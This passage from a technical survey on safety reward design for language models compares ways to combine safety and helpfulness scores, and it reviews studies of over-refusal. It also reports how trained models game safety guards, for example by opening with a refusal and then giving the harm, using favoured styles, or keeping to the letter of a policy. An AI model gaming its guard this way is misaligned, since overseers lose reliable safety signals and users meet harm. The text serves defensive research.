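If the two combined rewards are 0.72 and 0.09, the first logarithm is 2.1. If the worse response scores 0.0009 instead, the logarithm rises to 6.7, although a response that scores 0.09 is already plainly bad. A guard that gives probabilities extremely close to 0 can therefore dominate this kind of training, whereas in GRPO the difference between 0.09 and 0.0009 would hardly matter.

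The next table gives the REINFORCE++ results. The first number in each cell comes from training with safety scores from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general chat model, and the second from training with scores from CSRM. The next part explains the recalculation in the last column.

| Organisation | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score | Combined score, violations negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab book publisher | 0.916 / 0.766 | 3.80 / 4.75 | 3.48 / 3.60 | 3.15 / 2.46 |
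| Film producer | 0.866 / 0.810 | 3.49 / 4.93 | 3.11 / 3.98 | 2.73 / 3.03 |
| Game developer | 0.869 / 0.797 | 3.59 / 4.72 | 3.10 / 3.71 | 2.60 / 2.70 |
| Language-learning company | 0.931 / 0.825 | 3.04 / 4.71 | 2.83 / 3.88 | 2.62 / 3.06 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.941 / 0.850 | 4.12 / 4.89 | 3.90 / 4.17 | 3.69 / 3.44 |

CSRM has the best combined score for every organisation with both training methods, and it also beats Llama Guard 3. With REINFORCE++, though, its models are less safe than the baseline's in all five cases.

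The published table has some apparent inconsistencies. The accompanying text mentions four policies, but the table lists five, the number that Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) wrote for CoSApien in *Controllable Safety Alignment*. Two of Llama Guard 3's rows are identical. The language-learning company's combined score before training is listed as 0.355, but the other figures imply about 3.6. Anyone relying on a particular number should check it against the latest version of the paper.

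### Whether a combined score should decide

For the Arab publisher, CSRM has a higher combined score than the baseline, 3.60 to 3.48. But if the safety figure is the share of safe responses, 23% of the responses from CSRM's model break the policy, compared with 8% from the baseline's model. The publisher's books are for children, so it may well prefer the baseline's model, even though that model is less helpful.

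One sample response shows how the score can hide a policy violation. The prompt asks for a story about teenagers having fun at a bar, and the publisher's policy bans any reference to alcoholic drinks. The CSRM-trained model describes fruit juices and mocktails but adds that they were as delicious as "their alcoholic counterparts". The researchers present this as the best of the three responses, and it probably is the best story, but that reference to alcoholic drinks breaks the policy as written.

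The result also depends on how the score treats violations. The published figures are consistent with an average in which an unsafe response counts as zero, the same as a useless reply. Zhang and colleagues instead defined the score by counting a safe response as +1 and an unsafe one as −1, then multiplying by helpfulness, so a helpful violation lowers the total. Doubling the published combined score and subtracting the helpfulness score converts it to this version, shown in the last column of the table. The baseline now leads for the Arab publisher and the public prosecutor. With reward distillation, it also leads for the language-learning company, by 3.38 to 3.31.

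Suppose the penalty for each violation is $\lambda$ times the response's helpfulness, so that $\lambda=0$ gives the published score and $\lambda=1$ gives the original definition. The baseline overtakes CSRM at the following values of $\lambda$.

| Organisation | Baseline leads when $\lambda$ is above |
|---|---|
| Arab book publisher | 0.16 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.53 |
| Game developer | 1.19 |
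| Film producer | 1.53 |
| Language-learning company | 1.73 |

CSRM's lead is fairly robust for the film producer and the language-learning company, but even a small penalty erases its lead for the Arab publisher. CoSApien's small size adds more uncertainty, because one prompt out of 40 accounts for 0.025 of the safety score.

The two definitions of the combined score also rank training methods differently. With CSRM as the reward, the game developer's model scored 0.975 for safety and 3.68 for helpfulness after reward distillation, and 0.797 for safety and 4.72 for helpfulness after REINFORCE++. The REINFORCE++ model had about eight times as many violations, but its published combined score is higher, at 3.71 against 3.50, so a team that looked only at that score would choose it. Under the original definition, the distilled model scores higher, at 3.33 against 2.70.

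CSRM's lower safety may partly reflect the weight placed on safety in the reward. The researchers varied this weight for only one organisation, the Arab publisher, by rescaling the safety log-odds. They report that CSRM gave a better trade-off between safety and helpfulness than the other reward models at every setting. A team could therefore train with more weight on safety and probably still get a more helpful model than the baseline's.

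A combined score is convenient for comparing many training runs, but a team shouldn't use it to choose which model to use. It is better to set a minimum safety level for each category in the written policy and then pick the most helpful model that meets every minimum.

### Different rewards for harmful and benign prompts

If a team knows in advance which prompts are harmful, it can reward different behaviour on harmful and harmless prompts. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* does this with labels from Qwen3Guard, a fixed-policy guard. Excluding penalties for formatting and tool errors, the rewards are as follows:

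| Response | Harmful prompt | Benign prompt that looks sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Answer that the guard labels safe | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer that the guard labels unsafe | 0 | 1.0 |

On benign prompts, an answer earns at least 1.0, twice the reward for a refusal, even when the guard wrongly flags it. Answering therefore always earns more than refusing, however high the guard's false-positive rate is. However, the design relies heavily on correct prompt labels, because a harmful answer also earns at least 1.0 if its prompt is in the benign set by mistake.

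The researchers trained Qwen3 models that could look up safety rules with a tool. After fine-tuning on examples, the 4-billion-parameter model responded safely to 96.0% of harmful prompts and refused 16.3% of benign ones. Reinforcement learning raised the safety rate to 98.9% and cut refusals of benign prompts to 6.0%. In the main run, the researchers also reweighted the advantages to discourage unnecessary look-ups. Plain GRPO with the same rewards reached 99.1% safety and 4.4% refusals, so the rewards were enough to reduce refusals without the reweighting.

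These results are probably inflated, because Qwen3Guard both supplied the rewards and judged the final models, and the benign training prompts came from OR-Bench. The largest improvement was on that benchmark's hard prompts, where refusals fell from 47.2% to 6.0%. With neither the fine-tuning stage nor a look-up tool, reinforcement learning left the model more than 10 percentage points less safe, so the rewards were not sufficient by themselves.

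### Beam's safety training

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar split at a much larger scale. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company trained one version for capability and another for safety and alignment, then trained the final model to imitate both (distillation).

Safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the second version's reinforcement learning mixture, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. A judge received each task with its label, "harmful" or "harmless", and classified the model's response as an answer, a refusal or a pivot to something safer. The model passed a harmless task only by answering, and a harmful task by refusing or pivoting. Where the final message alone could mislead the judge, it also received the original intent behind a disguised request or the unsafe action to look for in an agent's task.

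Reflection AI reports that during reinforcement learning, refusal of harmful requests (including pivots) rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. During distillation, refusal fell by 4.4% and compliance rose by 9.9%. The table's scores for earlier stages are calculated backwards from the final model's scores, assuming that each change is relative to the stage before it.

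| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | about 86% | about 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 93% | about 74% |
| After distillation (final model) | 88.9% | 81.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised scores by about 7 points on harmful requests and lowered them by about 9 on harmless ones, even though the judge marked unnecessary refusals as failures. A likely reason is that the training mixture had five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so a model that refused everything would pass 83% of all tasks. The Qwen3 experiment above used about five benign prompts for every two harmful ones, and refusals of benign prompts fell. The two projects differ in many other ways, so confirming this explanation would require a run that changes only the ratio.

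Model size also affected the results. When Reflection AI increased the safety version from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters in an earlier iteration, using the same data and method, over-refusal fell by 48.7% and the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. A team that tests a reward on a small model may therefore see more over-refusal than it would with a large one.

Beam's reward scores a bare refusal and a helpful alternative the same on harmful tasks, so it doesn't train the model to prefer the alternative. It also uses prompt labels to encode what Reflection AI's policy allows. If the company changed that policy, it would have to relabel the affected prompts before training on them again.

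### Opposite rewards for reasoning and answer

Kim and Kumar trained SEAR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, with a different reward for each. On harmful prompts, they reward the reasoning for being more harmful, up to a cap of 0.3, and the answer for being safer. They score both with OpenAI's Moderation API, a fixed classifier that takes no written policy. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a preference model's score and a refusal check by GPT-5-mini.

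Rewarding harmful reasoning is meant to make a model think through the dangerous reading of an ambiguous prompt, so that it can tell more accurately whether that reading applies. Kim and Kumar found that existing reasoning models rarely do this. The models' reasoning is usually safe throughout, and when it becomes harmful, the answer tends to be harmful too.

Adding the two scores doesn't work well. If one rollout scores 0.3 for its reasoning and 0.7 for its answer, and another scores 0 and 1.0, both total 1.0, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. SEAR's final method calculates separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer, so it would reinforce the first rollout's reasoning and the second rollout's answer.

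The researchers first tried two simpler versions. When they used the sum as a single reward, the reasoning kept getting more harmful after the answers were already safe, and the model became less helpful on harmless prompts. When they excluded rollouts whose answers already had the highest safety score, the reasoning became less harmful, although they wanted it to become more harmful. Using separate advantages kept the answers safe and let harmful reasoning increase without growing uncontrollably.

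They summarised safety under attack and compliance with harmless prompts in one number, where 1 is perfect.

| Reward | Combined result |
|---|---|
| Answer safety only | 0.892 |
| Reasoning and answer scores added together | 0.910 |
| Separate rewards for reasoning and answer | 0.930 |

Each result comes from one model, made by averaging the weights of four training runs, so the table doesn't show how much the runs varied. The summary number is a quadratic mean, which favours lopsided results. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, while one that was right on 70% of both kinds of prompt would score 0.70. The ranking is useful evidence, but a team should look at safety and compliance separately.

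SEAR also did better when an attacker replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. On ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, its answers scored 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for the model trained only on answer safety. The Moderation API both scored these answers and supplied the reward, so part of the advantage may be specific to that classifier.

This design is suitable only if users can't read the reasoning. For example, the shop's chatbot might work out in detail how to open the neighbour's door and then decline to explain it. Separate advantages are more widely useful because a team could use them to penalise harmful details in the reasoning without penalising a good answer that follows.

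### Choosing a rule

The next table shows how the three rules treat the same replies differently, using the earlier example of the customer who wants to feed the neighbour's cat. It adds a version of the instructions that the grader considers a minor violation. Under the threshold rule, the reward is the helpfulness score if the safety score is at least 0.9 and −1 otherwise. The last column uses Beam's rule for a harmful prompt, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

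| Reply | Multiplying | Threshold | Harmful-prompt reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, definite violation ($s=0.10$) | 0.095 | −1 | 0 |
| Instructions, minor violation ($s=0.70$) | 0.665 | −1 | 0 |
| Partial answer with alternatives ($s=0.95$) | 0.570 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Bare refusal ($s=1.00$) | 0.100 | 0.10 | 1 |

Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores works best for a policy that permits part of an answer and forbids the rest, provided the guard can grade severity. Small errors in the safety score change the reward only slightly. If the guard's score moves from 0.89 to 0.91, the product rises by about 2%. But the table shows that multiplying can give a minor violation a higher reward than a compliant answer, so it is a poor choice for rules that allow no exceptions.

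A threshold is better for those rules, because no amount of helpfulness can make up for a violation. It also works with a guard that returns only a label. Its drawback is that the reward changes suddenly at the cutoff. The same move from 0.89 to 0.91 raises the partial answer's reward from −1 to 0.60. The guard therefore has to be accurate near the cutoff, and a false positive lowers the reward more than it does with multiplication. Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward is a threshold rule with an extra cap for refusals.

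Separate rewards for harmful and benign prompts are suitable when the right behaviour is clear from the prompt. They can require a plain refusal on harmful prompts and penalise it on benign ones, and they can protect benign answers from the guard's false positives. They don't work for prompts that are partly allowed, which CoSApien includes many of on purpose. In one example, a user asks the game developer's chatbot for a duel with wooden swords, which its policy allows, and a sexual scene, which it forbids. Neither "harmful" nor "benign" fits this prompt, and the best response is to write only the duel.

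Prompt labels also depend on the written policy. A question about how burglars defeat locks is benign under the shop's current O1 but would become harmful if the shop banned all descriptions of burglary. If the team used separate rewards, it would have to review the label of every prompt that the edit might affect before training again. Under either of the other two rules, it could put the new text in the policy-conditioned guard's prompt and retrain without that review.

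The shop could also combine these rules. It could use a plain refusal reward for the few requests its policy always forbids, such as requests for a named person's home address. For other requests, it could multiply the two scores if its guard grades severity well and use a threshold if it doesn't.

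## Detecting a model that games the guard

A rising reward can mean that the trained model is becoming safer or that it is learning what the guard gets wrong. The reward looks the same in both cases, so a team has to detect gaming with other judges and with people. Gaming can take three forms:

- The remaining harmful answers move to topics or styles on which the guard is confidently wrong.
- Answers acquire surface features, such as a reassuring tone, that lower the guard's estimate of harm while the content stays the same.
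- Answers keep to the letter of the written policy but not its purpose. For example, O3 forbids the hardware shop's chatbot to give out a named person's home address, and the chatbot could describe the way to that person's house instead.

Researchers have measured the shift toward confident errors during safety training. The evidence on surface features comes mostly from editing finished responses, and the best evidence on following only the letter of a policy comes from medicine and science. None of this evidence comes from a safety reward that takes different written policies as input. The CSRM paper, *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, includes no targeted study of reward hacking and leaves it to future work.

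### The share and the amount of passed harm

*Jev-as-a-Reward* has the most direct measurements. Its judge, Jev, answered one fixed question about whether a response helps cause harm, so these are fixed-question results. Using the same confidence threshold as in the offline test (0.93), the researchers tracked confident misses with two measures, the gate-pass rate (GPR) and the passed-harm rate (PHR):

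$$\text{GPR}=\frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{harmful responses}},\qquad \text{PHR}=\frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{all responses}}$$

GPR and PHR count only responses to harmful prompts. GPR is the share of the harmful responses that the judge confidently passes. PHR is the share of all counted responses that are harmful and confidently passed, so it equals GPR multiplied by the overall rate of harmful responses. One can therefore rise while the other falls, as the table shows with invented counts for 10,000 responses at each point.

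| | Harmful responses | Confidently passed | GPR | PHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 1.5% |
| Late, run A | 300 | 60 | 20% | 0.6% |
| Late, run B | 800 | 240 | 30% | 2.4% |

In run A, training removed 72% of the harm that the judge could detect and 60% of the harm that it confidently missed. Users would meet less of both kinds, but the missed kind became a larger share of the remaining harm, which the researchers call concentration. In run B, total harm also fell, but the model now produces more of the harm that the judge passes, which they call escape. A team would worry about both runs if it tracked only GPR, and about neither if it tracked only total harm.

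A guard can't be used to measure these numbers, because it labels its own misses as safe. The researchers therefore scored rollouts with two reference judges and kept those scores out of the reward. The main judge was Qwen3Guard, with "controversial" counted as safe, and the second was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a general model.

### Six rewards on two models

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. They updated small adapter matrices (LoRA) rather than all the weights. Of the 12,000 training prompts, 40% were harmful, 30% were borderline but harmless, and 30% were general instructions. Every condition rewarded the model for not refusing the harmless prompts, and the conditions differed mainly in the reward on harmful prompts.

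| Condition | Reward on harmful prompts |
|---|---|
| Probability | 1 minus Jev's probability of harm |
| Binary | 1 if Jev's probability of harm is below 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Delegation | Jev's probability when it is confident, otherwise a 0/1 verdict from GPT-4o-mini |
| GPT-4o-mini | A 0/1 verdict from GPT-4o-mini on every response |
| Helpfulness | Jev's probability, with a helpfulness score added on the other prompts |
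| WildGuard | 1 minus WildGuard's probability of harm |

Each condition had two runs with different random seeds. The binary and WildGuard conditions used Llama only, and three extra probability runs varied the KL penalty or the learning rate. The next table compares PHR in the first 50 steps with PHR in the second half of training for the main Llama runs. The last column shows the share of HarmBench's harmful requests that succeeded after training, which was 28.7% before training.

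| Condition | PHR by Qwen3Guard (%) | PHR by gpt-oss-120b (%) | HarmBench success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.48 → 0.54; 1.74 → 1.30 | 0.70 → 0.44; 1.12 → 0.72 | 4.0; 15.3 |
| Binary | 2.41 → 3.93; 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.42 → 1.98; 1.49 → 2.16 | 16.3; 16.7 |
| Delegation | 1.58 → 2.59; 1.65 → 2.27 | 1.03 → 1.11; 0.92 → 1.19 | 2.3; 9.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.67 → 2.71; 2.17 → 2.60 | 1.03 → 1.17; 1.41 → 1.29 | 6.0; 7.7 |
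| Helpfulness | 1.25 → 0.47; 1.43 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.41; 0.84 → 0.45 | 1.7; 3.3 |
| WildGuard | 0.27 → 0.21; 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01; 1.18 → 1.54 | 4.0; 6.3 |

Across both models, 11 runs used Jev's probability, with or without the helpfulness score. By Qwen3Guard's labels, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. By gpt-oss-120b's labels, it fell in 10. But the share rose in most of the runs. In the main run, the share rose from 14.3% to 18.1% while the amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54%, the same pattern as in run A above.

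The binary reward used the same judge but had the opposite effect. Passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs, the only significant rises in the study by Qwen3Guard's labels. HarmBench success fell in both runs, and the overall rate of harmful responses fell from 19.5% to 12.4% in the second, so a team relying on those figures would have accepted either model.

### Why the binary reward did worse

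The researchers attribute part of the problem to sparse, oversized signals. The signals were indeed sparse under the binary reward, where 92% of harmful-prompt groups on Llama had eight identical rewards and so gave no signal, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. Each step had about 13 harmful prompts, so the binary reward left about one group per step to learn from and the probability reward left three or four. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for the training library they used, lists the share of groups with identical rewards among the logged metrics as `frac_reward_zero_std`, so a team can monitor it without extra work.

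The "oversized" part is doubtful. In groups with a signal, the rewards had a standard deviation of about 0.41 under the binary reward and 0.06 under the probability reward. But according to the paper's appendix, training used group-normalised rewards, and the default in Hugging Face's documentation is to divide by the group's standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale. The difference would matter in a run without that division, such as one using Dr. GRPO.

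The advantage formula suggests a better explanation, although the researchers did not test it. Suppose seven rollouts are refusals that score 1.00 and the eighth is a harmful answer that Jev confidently passes at 0.95. Under the probability reward, the harmful answer gets an advantage of −2.65. Under the binary reward, all eight score 1, so every advantage is zero and training does not discourage the harmful answer. If Jev also flags one of the refusals, the binary reward gives the harmful answer an advantage of +0.38, the same as the refusals that passed. Magnifying small gaps in reward is a problem when every answer is harmless, but here it may have kept making harmful answers that Jev passes less common.

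The evidence against binary rewards is still limited. Passed harm also rose in the four Llama runs that used GPT-4o-mini's 0/1 verdicts, but not significantly. It fell slightly in the four equivalent Qwen2.5 runs. Nobody ran the binary condition on Qwen2.5. The Qwen team's earlier success with a 0/1 reward doesn't contradict the finding, because the team did not measure confident misses.

Averages over all prompts can also hide increases in harm that are concentrated in a few categories. Medical and mental-health requests made up a tenth of the harmful prompts, and the binary reward raised passed harm on them by 5.2 and 6.7 points. The increases on the other prompts, 1.1 and 1.2 points, were not significant. Medical and mental-health requests thus accounted for over a third of the total rise. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, and gpt-oss-120b's judgments showed no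 significant change on health prompts, so the finding is mainly a reason to report PHR for each category of the written policy.

### What one reference judge missed

With WildGuard as the reward, the rate of harmful responses fell from 8.8% to 0.4% in one run and from 10.1% to 0.6% in the other, according to Qwen3Guard's labels, and passed harm stayed flat. But according to gpt-oss-120b's labels, passed harm rose in both runs, significantly in the first, from 0.95% to 2.01%.

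Most of the responses behind the rise were of the kind described earlier, which open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such late responses unsafe. No person checked them, so gpt-oss-120b could be wrong. But the models also ended with worse scores than the original Llama on StrongREJECT, a benchmark with its own grader for harmful answers. This makes it more likely that the harm is real.

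If a team's reference judge resembles its guard, the two may share a blind spot, and the measurement won't show that the model is gaming the guard. A reference judge from a different model family, trained on different data, is a better choice, but it can still miss many of the same cases. In the offline test, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard each missed about half of the cases that Jev confidently missed.

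### Adding helpfulness

In the helpfulness condition, the reward on harmless prompts was

$$r=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h]}{4}-p_{\text{refusal}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[h]$ is Jev's average rating on a scale from 0 to 4 and $p_{\text{refusal}}$ is its probability that the response refuses. The reward on harmful prompts stayed the same. The table gives results in percent, with the two runs separated by a semicolon. The win rate compares answers to general instructions with the original model's, so 50 means no change.

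| Model | HarmBench success | Refusals on OR-Bench's hard prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Llama, after | 1.7; 3.3 | 42.8; 22.9 | 59.4; 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5, before | 24.0 | 17.9 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5, after | 2.7; 11.7 | 70.2; 26.6 | 44.1; 46.5 |

This was the best condition overall. Llama became much safer and slightly more helpful, while every saved Llama model from the plain probability condition was less helpful than the original. But two Qwen2.5 runs that differed only in random seed ended with over-refusal rates of 70.2% and 26.6%, so a single trial run is weak evidence of how much this kind of reward will raise refusals.

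### What people found in the suspected misses

Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two probability-reward runs on Llama. The sample included 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for 13.3% of these 60, with a plausible range of 5% to 23%. Counting a response as harmful if either annotator said so raises the figure to 33.3%. Based on the final labels, the reference judges therefore overstated how much harm Jev passed by a factor of seven to nine.

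The trends still hold if the reference judges overstated by a similar factor early in training. The audit can't confirm this because it sampled only responses from late in training.

The annotators agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator. No confident miss got a "harmful" label from both annotators.

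The low agreement also affects how to interpret another result. Jev confidently passed 10 responses in the sample that were harmful by the final label. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only the one that gpt-oss-120b had flagged. The researchers read this as a blind spot that stronger models share. It could equally mean that some of the 10 were borderline and the designated annotator was strict. Either way, a team can't rely on a stronger model to find confident misses and has to decide for itself where its written policy draws the line.

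A second judge did help where Jev was uncertain. Of nine harmful responses in that group, GPT-4o-mini caught seven and GPT-5.6-sol caught eight. But using a second judge also produced the many false positives reported earlier, so the researchers recommend using such judges for monitoring but not in the reward.

### How a judge's accuracy affects gaming

A judge's errors are easier to count in mathematics, where answers are known to be correct or not, than in safety, where researchers have to estimate them with other judges or with people. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on GSM8K. The reward was a judge's calibrated probability that a solution was correct, and the judge was given the problem and the solution but not the right answer. The table covers the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The AUC column shows how well each judge told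 correct solutions from wrong ones before training.

| Judge | AUC | Model's accuracy, start → step 150 | Wrong answers accepted, start → late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 33% → 30% | 28% → 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 33% → 21% | 27% → 89% |

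No combination of model and judge raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than four points. The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

A control run that used the true answers as the reward raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that model could have learned more from a better judge. The smaller model's gain of 2.2 points was too small to distinguish from zero, so the judge may not have been what limited it.

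Across 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within a model family, the larger judge did better. But size alone is a poor guide, because three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers late in training. Being much larger than the trained model didn't protect a judge either. The 1.5-billion-parameter model took 3.5 times as long to fool a judge five times its size as the 0.5-billion-parameter model took to fool one six times its size.

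Wang also looked for a measurement that would predict gaming before any training. The candidate that performed best on eight combinations did worse than plain AUC on three new judges. AUC is therefore useful for making a shortlist, but a team still needs a trial run.

Gaming grew even though these judges supplied probabilities, while passed harm shrank under Jev's probability. Jev's greater accuracy on its own task, with an AUC of 0.954 on WildGuardTest, may explain the difference. A likelier reason is that a safety-trained model can always score well honestly by refusing, which is harmless and earns nearly full reward, whereas a small model can't choose to get its sums right. If so, the risk of escape is greater with rewards that penalise refusing harmful requests, such as Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward. Jev's helpfulness condition doesn't test this, because it still gave full marks for refusing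 a harmful prompt. A team that uses a hybrid reward should therefore measure PHR itself.

Wrong answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, but those that fooled the larger Qwen judges sometimes did. A reference judge from a different model family may therefore catch crude gaming more easily than subtle gaming.

### Surface features

Safe answers tend to share features unrelated to why they are safe. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) points out that models commonly apologize when they refuse, so apologies correlate with safety in the data. A guard can learn that correlation, and a trained model can then exploit it.

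The size of the effect varies by judge and by feature. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses in other styles, which barely affected how people judged them. A storytelling style raised the miss rate by 24 percentage points for HarmBench's classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard, while bullet points slightly improved accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added fixed text before or after 600 otherwise unchanged replies. Most of the eight judges barely changed their verdicts, and text that only set a tone flipped up to 2.1% of verdicts from the more susceptible judges. Jev was similarly stable, and appending an opinion, a claim of authority or a comment about the response to 801 harmful answers flipped at most 1.7% of its harmful verdicts and none of the confident ones.

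Flip rates understate the risk in training, because a reward based on the guard's probability responds to changes too small to flip a verdict. To check whether the trained model has learned to make such changes, a team can have another model rewrite early and late rollouts in a plain style with the same content, then score the originals and rewrites with the guard. If rewriting lowers the reward more for late rollouts than for early ones, the trained model has probably learned a style that the guard favours. A person should check that the rewrites didn't change the content.

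The WildGuard runs are the closest thing to evidence of a model gaming the guard during safety training, since opening an answer with a refusal may have lowered WildGuard's estimate of harm. The researchers did not remove these refusals and rescore the answers, so this explanation is still a guess.

### Keeping to the letter of the policy

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated a scoring model's mistakes from gaps in the text it applies. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. A scoring model checked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that question. Three frontier models served as reference judges.

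The scorer's mistakes were measured as the share of criteria it newly marked as satisfied during training that all three reference judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, the share in medicine rose from 39% to 65% over training. With the more accurate gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Better scoring did not fix the gaps in the rubrics. After training with gpt-oss-120b, the reference judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, so the model learned to write long answers that included a lot.

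A safety policy mostly forbids things, so the equivalent failure should look different. The model can satisfy a list of prohibitions by refusing, or by giving forbidden help in a form that no rule mentions, such as directions to someone's house when the policy only prohibits sharing the address. How often safety training produces the second behavior is unknown.

The comparison with and without the rubric suggests that the shop could test for gaming by giving one judge O1 to O3 and another a short statement of their purpose, such as "do not help anyone enter or find another person's home". People would then read the responses that only the second judge rejects. A second guard with the same written policy can't detect gaming, because it would also find no broken rule. Removing the policy without stating its purpose would work less well than the two-judge test, because the judge would fall back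 on its own standard of safety, which may differ from the shop's.

Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a measure that needs no other judge. They put the rubric $C$ in the trained model's own prompt, sampled responses $o$ to each question $x$, and computed

$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\log \pi(o\mid x)-\log \pi(o\mid x,C)\big]\text{ per token}.$$

A $\Delta$ near zero means that the model writes much the same answers whether or not it can see the rubric. $\Delta$ had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference judges' scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. The training reward kept rising almost to the end, even when quality had already begun to fall. A team could try computing $\Delta$ with the written policy in place of the rubric, although nobody has tested it on safety. $\Delta$ can be used to tell when to stop training, but not to find gaps in the policy.

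### Reading the guard's internal activations

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, look for gaming inside the reward model. One language model, the Hacker, learns to earn high rewards by exploiting the reward model. A small classifier, the Auditor, reads the reward model's last internal layer and learns to separate the Hacker's responses from genuinely good ones. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor catches it, so both improve. A different model then trains on the reward

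$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma},$$

where $R$ is the original reward, $A$ is the Auditor's probability that the response is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets the severity.

In one comparison, the average reward was 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits, so the reward barely distinguished them. The Auditor's average scores were 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma=2$, the reward falls to 0.72 for a response with the genuine averages and to 0.04 for one with the exploit averages.

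On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training raised sycophancy (giving in when a user disagrees with a correct answer) from 34.1% to 67.6%, while with the gated reward it rose only to 36.4%. Cheating on programming tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9% without the Auditor and to 18.4% with it. Auditors trained on sycophancy worked well on long-windedness, and vice versa, but both worked poorly on code, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.58.

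The researchers did not test the method on a safety guard. It requires the reward model's internal activations, so a team could use it on a guard they can download but not on Jev, which is available only through an API. It may also miss failures that come from the reward model's training data, as when a guard has learned to treat refusals as safe. A team that makes the Auditor part of the reward also needs another way to measure gaming, because the trained model may learn to get past the Auditor too.

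### A four-stage check

*Jev-as-a-Reward* turns its measurements into a procedure that works with any guard that returns probabilities.

1. *Before training, freeze the guard's question and its confidence threshold.* The threshold is the lowest at which confident verdicts are at least 95% correct on 100 labelled responses. A sample that small is fragile. When the researchers reapplied the rule to a later version of Jev, one or two responses were enough to move the threshold from 0.93 to 0.86.
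2. *Test the guard offline on human-labelled responses.* The aim is to learn whether its confident errors are mostly misses or mostly false positives, and whether added sentences change its verdicts. Rescoring all 4,324 test items cost $0.14.
3. *Train, and compare PHR in the first 50 steps with PHR from step 150 onward.* The reward passes if the whole 95% interval for the change is below zero and fails if the whole interval is above zero. Anything else goes to the last stage, as does a significant rise by the second reference judge.
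4. *Have two people label about 200 late responses.* The sample should include responses that the guard passed and a reference judge flagged, responses that both passed, and responses on which the guard was uncertain.

The researchers fixed only the threshold rule in advance and derived the other criteria from these same runs, so no independent study has yet shown that the procedure works. The third stage also has a gap between its two windows. One run that used GPT-4o-mini's verdicts reached a HarmBench success rate of 73% at step 100, far worse than the untrained model, but recovered to 1.7% by step 200. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes closer monitoring, in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both score the model every 20 steps on prompts unlike those in training.

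Scoring the model's most likely answer to each held-out prompt would also show whether part of a fall in PHR comes from fewer mistakes caused by random sampling. PHR is measured on randomly sampled training rollouts. Wang found that accuracy on training rollouts rose early because sampling produced fewer stray mistakes, even when the model's most likely answers had not improved.

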